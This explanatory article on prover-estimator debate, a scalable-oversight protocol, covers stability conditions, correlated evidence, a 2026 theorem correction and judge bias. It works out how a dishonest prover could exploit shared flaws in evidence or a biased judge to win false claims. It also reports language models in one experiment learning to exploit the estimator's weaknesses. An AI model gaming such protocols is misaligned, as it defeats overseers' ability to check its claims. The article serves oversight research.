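- His probabilities for all the new subclaims are within 10 points of the truth. Otherwise Alice would pick one that isn't, and this wouldn't be the last such round.
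- By stability, the probability they imply for the current claim is within 5 points of the truth.
- His earlier probability was more than 10 points away, so it has moved by at least 5 points in the direction Alice predicted. She wins at least 0.05 of the stake.
- Her losses in earlier rounds add up to at most 1/80 + 1/80² + …, or less than 0.013 of this stake.

From then on Alice says "about right" and can't lose anything. If Bob keeps lying until the end, the human judge's answer exposes him. If he is nearly right from the start, Alice is guaranteed only the starting reward, which in a debate of three rounds is 1/80³, or 1/512,000, of the final stake.

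Many honest arguments don't meet the requirement, and an honest prover who has only an unstable argument loses, just as a dishonest one would. Barnes commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the requirement excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples in her original report, but thought the honest debaters in those experiments might have found more stable arguments by using more independent lines of evidence.

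### Replacing each judgement with a vote

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 version of the protocol gets its stability from a method John von Neumann used in 1956 to build reliable circuits from unreliable parts. For each basic question, it takes a majority vote over several pieces of evidence instead of relying on one human judgement.

Definition 8.1 of that version calls a problem s-supported if each question put to the human judge has s independent pieces of supporting evidence. Write O*(u) for the correct answer to a question u, and O(v₁), …, O(vₛ) for the answers that the s pieces of evidence give. In the form that the proof uses, each must satisfy

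P( O(vⱼ) = O*(u) | all the other answers ) > 1 − ε/(4n)

where n is the length of the problem. Independence comes in through the words after the bar. Even someone who learned that every other piece of evidence was misleading should still expect this one to be right.

Theorem 8.3 then says that enough support makes an argument stable. Suppose a person's judgements make it possible to check the answer in n^c steps, for some fixed c. If s is at least of the order of c^d, the problem has an argument with these properties:

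- Errors of up to ε in the probabilities of the subclaims change the probability of the conclusion by at most ε/2.
- The argument has a depth of d = log n / log(8/ε) − 1.
- Each split produces of the order of c × (8/ε)^c subclaims.

Majority votes limit the effect of Bob's errors. For example, let ε be 0.1 and c be 1, and assume the constants that the theorem leaves open are also 1. Each step in the argument then combines 80 majority votes, each over 33 pieces of evidence. The evidence is almost always right, but Bob's probabilities may be off by 10 points, so by his estimates each piece is wrong less than 15% of the time. The majority of 33 is then wrong less than once in 1,600. The chance that any of the 80 majorities is wrong is therefore at most 80/1,600, or 5%, which is ε/2.

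Voting can also make up for evidence that is much less reliable than the definition requires. If independent votes are each wrong with probability e, less than ½, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, says that

P(majority wrong) ≤ exp(−2s(½ − e)²)

When e is 1/3, the right-hand side is exp(−s/18):

| Pieces of evidence | Bound on a wrong majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 57% |
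| 50 | 6.2% |
| 100 | 0.4% |
| 200 | 0.0015% |

The bound is useless for a single vote, which is wrong only 33% of the time, but falls quickly after that.

The theorem requires a lot of evidence because the argument has votes at every level. With the same choices of ε and c, a problem of length 512,000 has a depth of two, so each basic question needs 33 × 33 = 1,089 independent pieces of evidence. Each split also produces 80 × 33 = 2,640 subclaims. The 2025 limit on the size of Bob's strategy therefore contains a factor of 2^5,280, a number with more than 1,500 digits. Bob may need less than this limit, but with a limit this large, the proof gives no practical assurance that he could defend himself.

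The prover must also be able to answer questions about the supporting evidence. Irving mentions a mathematical technique that rewrites a calculation so that it always has plenty of independent evidence, but without this requirement the protocol would accept evidence that no debater could work out.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues warned that queries to the judge can't verify that a problem is s-supported. Each query produces an answer about one piece of evidence, but independence depends on whether errors in different pieces occur together. If a hundred answers match, the evidence may be sound, or every piece may share the same mistake.

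Without votes, the protocol needs stability only to reward honest provers, and an unstable argument only makes it reject a true answer. But when votes replace human judgement at the bottom of the argument, the protocol treats the majority's answer as the truth. If the pieces of evidence share an error, the majority can be wrong, and a dishonest prover can win with a false claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that safety then also depends on independence.

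Brown-Cohen and Irving left open whether a person given three pieces of evidence can tell if the pieces are independent. In the comments, Jacob Pfau suggested testing debaters on questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, when the judge can't see the proof. He added that it is unclear what independent evidence would look like for such questions.

### One flaw behind every vote

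An August 2026 note on LessWrong, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, works out what happens if the votes are not independent. Its author says that nobody who works on debate protocols has checked it. The main formulas are correct, but one conclusion needs correcting.

Suppose each piece of evidence is wrong 10% of the time. With 100 independent pieces, Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability that the majority is wrong at no more than about one in 80 trillion. Now suppose all the errors come from a single hidden flaw, such as a faulty source that every piece relies on. Each piece is still wrong 10% of the time, so checking them individually reveals nothing unusual. But they are all wrong together, so the majority is also wrong 10% of the time, however many pieces there are.

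Shared sources in ordinary arguments usually cause a weaker connection, which the correlation κ between errors can measure. Let F be the fraction of votes that are wrong. Each vote's error has a variance of e(1 − e), and each pair of errors has a covariance of κe(1 − e). With s votes there are s variances and s(s − 1) covariances, so

variance of F = [s × e(1 − e) + s(s − 1) × κe(1 − e)] / s² = e(1 − e) × [1 + (s − 1)κ] / s

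For independent votes, the variance would be e(1 − e) divided by the number of votes. The correlated votes therefore have the same variance as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number of votes = s / [1 + (s − 1)κ]

As s grows, the equivalent number of independent votes approaches 1/κ but never reaches it. If κ is 0.01, ten billion votes vary as much as 100 independent ones. Taken at face value, the average correlation of 0.77 between the three AI forecasters' errors would limit any number of votes to the equivalent of 1.3 independent votes.

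It would be a mistake to put the effective number into Hoeffding's formula. Two sets of votes can have the same variance and very different chances of a wrong majority, because rare disasters add little to the variance. Cantelli's inequality gives a bound that needs only the average and the variance. Write σ² for the variance of F and t for the distance ½ − e between the average and a wrong majority. For any positive number λ, whenever F is at least ½, the quantity (F − e + λ)² is at least (t + λ)². Its average is σ² + λ², so

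P(F ≥ ½) ≤ (σ² + λ²) / (t + λ)²

The right-hand side is smallest when λ = σ²/t, which gives

P(F ≥ ½) ≤ σ² / (σ² + t²)

With e at 0.1 and κ at 0.01, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Votes | Effective number | Cantelli's bound | Hoeffding's bound if the votes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.8% | 4.1% |
| 100 | 50 | 1.1% | 1 in 80 trillion |
| 1,000 | 91 | 0.61% | 1 in 10¹³⁹ |
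| No limit | 100 | 0.56% | 0 |

So a correlation of 0.01 can leave the majority wrong about once in 180 questions, however much evidence the prover supplies.

When the correlation is small, a prover does better with a flaw that makes each vote wrong just over half the time than with one that spoils every vote, the note's example of the worst case for any given correlation. The milder flaw is enough to make the majority fail when there are very many votes. A flaw that spoils every vote creates so much correlation that, with κ at 0.01, it can occur only 0.11% of the time. The milder flaw can occur almost 0.56% of the time, if the votes are wrong about 9.8% of the time otherwise. Cantelli's bound is therefore the right ceiling here, and the milder flaw reaches it.

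The bound is too pessimistic for high correlations. If κ is 1, it allows the majority to be wrong up to 36% of the time, but all the votes then agree, so the majority is wrong only 10% of the time. Since the votes are wrong 10% of the time on average, the chance that at least half of them are wrong is at most 20%, whatever the correlation. This simpler limit is tighter once κ exceeds 0.44.

Votes at different levels of an argument can share a flaw too, especially if one prover supplies all the evidence. The theorem relies on each level of voting to remove errors left by the level below, but voting does not remove a flaw that affects every level.

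The note proposes estimating κ from many past debates and refusing to rely on the votes when Cantelli's bound is too high. This would help against errors that recur often, but an auditor who examined 100 past questions would have a 57% chance of not seeing a flaw that occurs 0.56% of the time. The note also points out that a patient prover could build up a clean record before using correlated evidence.

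### A first test on language models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two copies of a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, as prover and estimator in debates over multiple-choice questions about passages, often several thousand words long. Two larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge. They checked each final claim several times, and the majority decided.

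Guan and Hou report that the protocol consistently failed to produce truthful or robust reasoning. The models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative behaviour. Guan and Hou argue that model size isn't the only cause, and that training won't necessarily find a strategy that is optimal in theory.

This is weak evidence against the protocol itself. A model with a billion parameters may be too limited for either role, and the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability before it was trained. The protocol also requires the estimator's reward to be the opposite of the prover's, but Guan and Hou trained the estimator to make its probabilities match the larger models' verdicts.

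Guan and Hou's experiment also did not test independent support, because its votes came from repeated checks of a single claim rather than separate pieces of evidence for it. Repeating a check can correct an occasional slip, but a model that misunderstands the passage may make the same mistake every time. Guan and Hou describe stability and s-support as the same condition, but in the 2025 theorem s-support is one way of obtaining stability.

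## The 2026 correction: a condition that tolerates correlated errors

The 2025 version of prover-estimator debate left open how anyone could check that votes were independent, and its main theorem was wrong. On 23 July 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues released a revision with three new authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun. They report in a footnote that the error came from how the earlier preprint defined stability, and that the new authors found and fixed it.

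The corrected definition makes no assumption about which errors occur together, so the revision no longer needs independent evidence and drops the section on independent support.

### What the old definition missed

Bob's probability for each of Alice's subclaims may depend on the answers to earlier ones. The 2025 definition considered only estimates that stay within ε of the truth whatever those earlier answers are, but Bob can also give estimates that are off by more than ε for some of those answers.

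Suppose a claim is true if most of five subclaims are true, and in fact all five are. Bob gives the first a probability of 90%. He says the other four are certainly true if the first is true, and certainly false if it is false. This gives each subclaim, taken by itself, a probability of 90%, so Bob is off by 10 percentage points on each. He is also off by 10 points on the claim, because by his account all five subclaims are false if the first is.

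With ε at 10 points, the 2025 definition allowed an error of only 5 points in the conclusion. A majority of five subclaims would easily meet this if Bob had to stay within 10 points after every possible set of earlier answers, because the majority would then be wrong less than 1% of the time. His actual estimates don't meet that requirement, because when the first subclaim is false, he is off by 100 points on the other four.

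Alice usually can't see this. The protocol draws answers from Bob's probabilities, and nine times out of ten it draws "true" for the first subclaim. His remaining estimates are then exactly right, so the largest error Alice can find is 10 points. The 2025 proof applied the stability condition whenever a particular debate contained no larger errors, but the condition also required errors to be small after the answers the protocol didn't draw.

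The 2026 condition, ρ-stability, looks at each sub-answer separately. An argument is ρ-stable if the following holds for every ε:

if each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε

The probabilities in the first half are marginal, meaning they average over everything that might happen to the other sub-answers. The limit must hold whether the errors are independent, always coincide, never coincide, or follow some other pattern.

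| | 2025 definition | 2026 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Error that must be small | Error on each subclaim, whatever the earlier answers | Error on each subclaim taken by itself |
| Permitted error in the conclusion | ε/2 | ρ × ε |
| Errors that all occur together | Not covered | Covered |

### How much a rule can multiply errors

We can find ρ for a given rule by imagining an adversary who tries to make the conclusion wrong as often as possible. The adversary decides which errors coincide, but can make each sub-answer wrong at most a fraction ε of the time.

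In a conjunction of q true parts, an error in any one part reverses the conclusion, so the adversary does the most damage by making each error occur on a different occasion. The conclusion is then wrong with probability q × ε, and ρ = q. For ten parts that are each wrong 1% of the time, this probability is 10%. Making the errors independent would lower it only to 9.6%, but if they all came from one shared flaw, it would fall to 1%.

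For a majority vote, suppose a share m of the votes correctly supports the conclusion, where m is more than one half. To reverse the result, the adversary has to spoil enough of these votes to bring their share down to one half, so at least m − 1/2 of all the votes must change. On average, at most m × ε of all the votes are supporting votes that have gone wrong. Therefore

P(conclusion wrong) × (m − 1/2) ≤ m × ε

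and so ρ = m/(m − 1/2). The adversary achieves this by saving up errors until just enough of them can occur together, as the sender did in Levy and colleagues' scheme with three reports.

| Rule and correct sub-answers | Worst pattern of errors | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| At least one part must be true, and several are | All the true parts fail together | 1 |
| Majority vote, unanimous | Half the votes fail together | 2 |
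| Majority vote, 75% in support | A third of the supporting votes fail together | 3 |
| Majority vote, two thirds in support | A quarter of the supporting votes fail together | 4 |
| Conjunction of ten true parts | One part fails at a time | 10 |
| Majority vote, 51% in support | One supporting vote in 51 fails at a time | 51 |

These values for majority votes count a tie as a wrong conclusion. With a small odd number of votes, ρ is a little lower. Three unanimous votes have a ρ of 1.5, because two of the three must fail for the conclusion to be wrong.

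Extra votes therefore give no protection in the worst case, because ρ depends mainly on how one-sided the votes are. A thousand votes with two thirds in support have about the same ρ as a hundred with the same split. For the hidden flaw in the LessWrong note, which makes every vote wrong 10% of the time, a unanimous vote has a ρ of 2, so the limit on the error is 20%, twice the actual error.

No rule that depends on its sub-answers can have a ρ below 1, because all the sub-answers that matter might be wrong at once. The 2025 definition required errors to halve at every step, which is possible when errors are independent. But the most a rule can guarantee for every pattern of errors is that they don't increase. The corrected protocol therefore has to handle errors that grow.

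### Fractional block sensitivity

Brown-Cohen and colleagues connect ρ to fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from complexity theory. The used-car debate between Alice and Bob shows how it works.

Suppose the conclusion is that the car will more likely than not last three years, and the sub-answers say whether each of the eight facts is true. Five of the facts are pros, which multiply the odds that the car will last by 4, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.2. The other three are cons, which together divide the odds by 13, leaving odds of 3.32 to 1. For simplicity, a fact that the judge wrongly takes to be false drops out of the calculation.

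A block is a set of sub-answers that would reverse the conclusion if all of them were wrong. Here, the pros in a block must together multiply the odds by at least 3.32. The service history, with a factor of 4, is a block by itself. The engine test, with a factor of 3, forms a block with any one of the three weaker pros. The three weaker pros together also form a block.

The adversary decides how often to use each block, subject to the limit on every fact. If each fact may be wrong 3% of the time, the best plan is:

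| Facts that are wrong together | How often |
|---|---|
| Service history | 3% |
| Engine test and low mileage | 1% |
| Engine test and the model's repair record | 1% |
| Engine test and garage | 1% |
| Low mileage, repair record and garage | 2% |

Each of the five pros is wrong exactly 3% of the time, and the conclusion is wrong 8% of the time, so ρ is 8/3, or about 2.7. In general, fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight the blocks can have if, for each sub-answer, the blocks containing it have a total weight of at most 1. Here, the weights are the percentages in the table divided by 3%. Ordinary block sensitivity is the largest number of blocks that don't overlap, which is two here.

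This is the worst plan, so 8/3 is the upper limit even if the garage and the service history have a common cause. The calculation assumes the likelihood ratios are correct. It limits the harm from mistakes about whether the facts are true, but it doesn't correct a judge who gives two overlapping facts their full weight.

### What an honest prover can earn

The corrected theorem, like the old one, has two halves. Completeness guarantees that an honest prover earns a reward, and soundness limits what a dishonest one can earn.

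The completeness guarantee is that if Alice has a ρ-stable argument with d levels of subclaims and can correctly answer every question in it, she earns on average at least 1/ρ^(d+1) of the final stake, whatever Bob does. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1/4⁴, or 1/256. The 2025 guarantee was 1/512,000 in the example with two levels.

These numbers illustrate the proof. Each stake is ρ times the one before, so the stakes are 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1, and the starting reward is 1/256. Let ε₃ be the error in Bob's probability for the original claim, and let ε₂, ε₁ and ε₀ be his errors on the subclaims Alice picks in later rounds. She always picks the subclaim on which he is furthest from the truth.

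1. Since no subclaim has an error larger than ε₂, Bob's new probabilities imply a probability for the original claim that is off by at most 4ε₂.
2. Alice knows the right answer, so she knows in which direction Bob was wrong. If his implied probability moves towards the truth, she wins, and if it moves away, she loses. Her gain in the first round is at least (1/64) × (ε₃ − 4ε₂).
3. The same reasoning gives her at least (1/16) × (ε₂ − 4ε₁) in the next round and (1/4) × (ε₁ − 4ε₀) in the one after that.
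4. In the last round the human judge gives the correct answer, and she wins ε₀.

When we add these up, everything except the first term cancels:

(1/64)ε₃ − (1/16)ε₂ + (1/16)ε₂ − (1/4)ε₁ + (1/4)ε₁ − ε₀ + ε₀ = ε₃/64

Alice also receives the starting reward of 1/256 with probability 1 − ε₃. Any error Bob makes at the start raises her reward from the debate by more than it reduces her starting reward, so her total is never below 1/256.

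For example, Bob might give a true claim a probability of only 40%, an error of 60 points. If two thirds of the subclaims support it, he can make his estimates consistent while being off by only 15 points on each subclaim, 3.75 points one level further down, and about 0.94 points at the level below that. His error shrinks by a factor of four at each level, but the stake grows by a factor of four. When the judge exposes him, Alice wins 0.6/64, or about 0.0094, of the final stake.

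The new theorem also covers the arguments that Barnes said the 2025 requirement excluded, such as a proof that needs every step, but it guarantees an honest prover very little for them. A proof with 1,024 steps, split in two at each level, has a ρ of 2 and ten levels, so the guarantee is 1/2,048. Splitting it into 32 parts at a time lowers the guarantee to 1/32,768. For a majority argument of the same size, with 32 subclaims at each split and two thirds of them in support, the guarantee is about 1/64.

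### Why a dishonest prover still can't profit

Soundness doesn't depend on ρ or on how errors are related. For any strategy that Alice might use, Bob has a reply that limits her average reward to

(fraction of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a margin that Bob can make smaller by using more computation. With ρ at 4 and three levels, a prover who is right about 60% of questions earns at most 0.6/256 plus this margin. Always telling the truth would earn at least 1/256.

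Bob's reply consists of probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth by any test she is able to carry out. Such probabilities limit each of her sources of reward:

- She gets the starting reward when her answer matches a draw from Bob's probability. If this happened noticeably more often than her answer matched the truth, the comparison would itself be a test that told the two apart.
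- In the middle rounds, she has to predict how Bob's implied probability will differ from his earlier one. Neither differs from the truth in a way that she can predict, so on average she gains almost nothing from the gap between them.
- In the last round, the judge's answer replaces the implied probability, and the same reasoning applies.

The revision does not replace human judgement with majority votes, so a flaw shared by many votes can no longer make a false claim win. A large ρ in an honest argument reduces the reward for honesty but does not increase the reward for lying. The protocol still rejects true claims that have only unstable arguments, but one stable argument is enough, however many unstable ones there are.

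They also show that the right answer wins in equilibrium if the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator then responds to it. Whether training reaches such an equilibrium is an empirical question. A high average reward for Alice is reassuring only if Bob plays well, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a trained estimator will.

### The price of many pieces of evidence

Bob's reply is expensive when a claim has many subclaims. He needs a probability for every combination of answers, and q yes-or-no subclaims have 2^q combinations. The bound on his computation grows as 2^(3q):

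| Subclaims in each split | 2^(3q) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 512 |
| 5 | 32,768 |
| 10 | about 1 billion |
| 33 | about 6 × 10²⁹ |
| 100 | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require q to be a constant that doesn't grow with the size of the problem, and in practice q has to be small. This conflicts with the cases where adding up pros and cons seemed most useful, in which a hundred weak considerations all bear directly on one claim.

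Alice could group the considerations, but this changes the argument. Taking a majority in each group and then a majority of the groups may give the wrong result. Suppose she splits nine considerations, five of which support a claim, into three groups of three. If the groups contain three, one and one supporting considerations, the claim loses two groups to one.

She can avoid this by claiming a minimum count for each group, such as "at least seven of these ten support the claim". But her conclusion is then a conjunction, because it needs every count to be right. With ten groups of ten, ρ is 10 and there are two levels, which guarantees her 1/1,000 of the final stake. A single split into a hundred considerations, 67 of them in support, would guarantee her about 1/16 of it, but the bound on Bob's computation would then contain the last number in the table.

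Bob may need a much smaller strategy than the bound allows. He might find good probabilities by a shortcut, especially if the considerations have a simple structure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether there are also lower bounds on the size of his strategy, which would show how much of that size is unavoidable.

### When the human judge is wrong

ρ-stability limits the effect of Bob's errors about the sub-answers. It doesn't cover errors by the human judge, whose answer in the last round the protocol takes as the truth. Without the 2025 votes, nothing filters out the judge's mistakes.

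In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people consistently rated negatively worded claims as improbable. He thought Alice would have the advantage, because she writes the subclaims and picks which one to examine.

A small example supports his worry. Suppose Alice's subclaims include "the beam will hold" and "the beam won't break". They mean the same thing, but a biased judge accepts the first and rejects the second. To be consistent, Bob has to give both the same probability p. Alice can then say p is too low for the first and win 1 − p of the stake, or say it is too high for the second and win p, so she can always win at least half the stake. If Bob gives them different probabilities to match the judge, she can catch him in the inconsistency.

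Irving replied that debate is a fast way to evaluate a much larger computation, in which people would answer the questions on every branch. Systematic bias can make that computation unsafe even before debate is used to evaluate it. He added that a different protocol might withstand some kinds of bias.

Irving (2025) had proposed one such protocol a month earlier in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, say 1%, but that nobody knows which. Bob, who is trying to show that Alice's claim is false, may replace the judge's answers with anything he likes on up to 1% of all questions. If both debaters have unlimited abilities, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any errors on up to 1% of questions.

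This resembles ρ-stability because the protocol sets a limit on errors and then lets an opponent arrange them in the most damaging way. Bob can place all the errors on questions about a single faulty source, so Alice can't win by assuming that people's mistakes are independent.

It is difficult to decide whether the 1% should be a fraction of the questions people ordinarily face or of the questions that trained debaters put to the judge. People might be right about 99% of ordinary questions, while debaters learn to steer nearly every debate towards the remaining 1%. Researchers can observe which questions the trained debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of those correctly.

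Bob's set of questions is also too large for him to write down. Irving suggests taking a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate. Whenever the judge is about to answer a question, Cliff says whether Bob may replace the answer, and is then reset so that he can't adapt to what he has heard. Asking Cliff about randomly chosen questions makes it possible to check that he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff has to anticipate the whole debate, which could be very hard, and Irving didn't know how to let him work out his choices as the debate proceeds.

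Wei Dai, commenting on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, asked how anyone could measure the error rate when many of the questions have no known answers. Irving replied that in some cases larger teams with more expertise and time could produce better answers for comparison. Otherwise, developers could raise the permitted fraction until the protocol stopped making useful progress, then lower it a little. He admitted that this option "isn't amazing". It would show how much protection is possible while the protocol still makes useful progress, but it would not measure how often people are wrong.

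Wei Dai also gave an example in which Bob has too much power. The debate is about whether a particular program will ever stop running, and the judge can answer such questions about any program. Questions that bear on this program are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob can replace all the relevant answers. Unless Alice can prove the answer without the judge, she will struggle to win even when she is right. The same would apply to any narrow topic if Bob chooses which answers to replace after hearing the question.

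Systematic errors by judges are a practical concern. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause them in scalable oversight. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that later protocols will protect against such errors.

### Who checks for independence now

After the revision, one theorem no longer requires independent evidence, but people who assess AI systems still have to combine related evidence. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that if AI agents do much of the research on making AI safe, people could combine individually correct results into an overconfident assessment of safety. The paper adds that agents with the same weights, data and training may produce more correlated work than human researchers do.

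An accompanying post, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, lists debate among the existing protocols that may fail here because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence. The paper dates from May 2026, two months before the correction, but the correction doesn't resolve this objection. ρ-stability applies when correct sub-answers settle the conclusion. But someone with ten favourable safety tests has to know how much confidence they justify together, which depends on how likely all ten are to miss the same danger.

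The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) funds research on such questions through its Alignment Project, which *Computational Complexity Theory* describes as a global fund of over £15 million. In computational complexity theory, UK AISI invites work on formal guarantees for scalable oversight protocols and on proofs that some guarantees are impossible. According to *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, the Alignment Project also lists the difficulty of verifying independence as a problem.

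That note appeared a month after the revision but analyses the theorem the revision removed. Its formulas remain useful for other systems that rely on majority votes, such as panels of language models. By 25 August nobody had replied to it.
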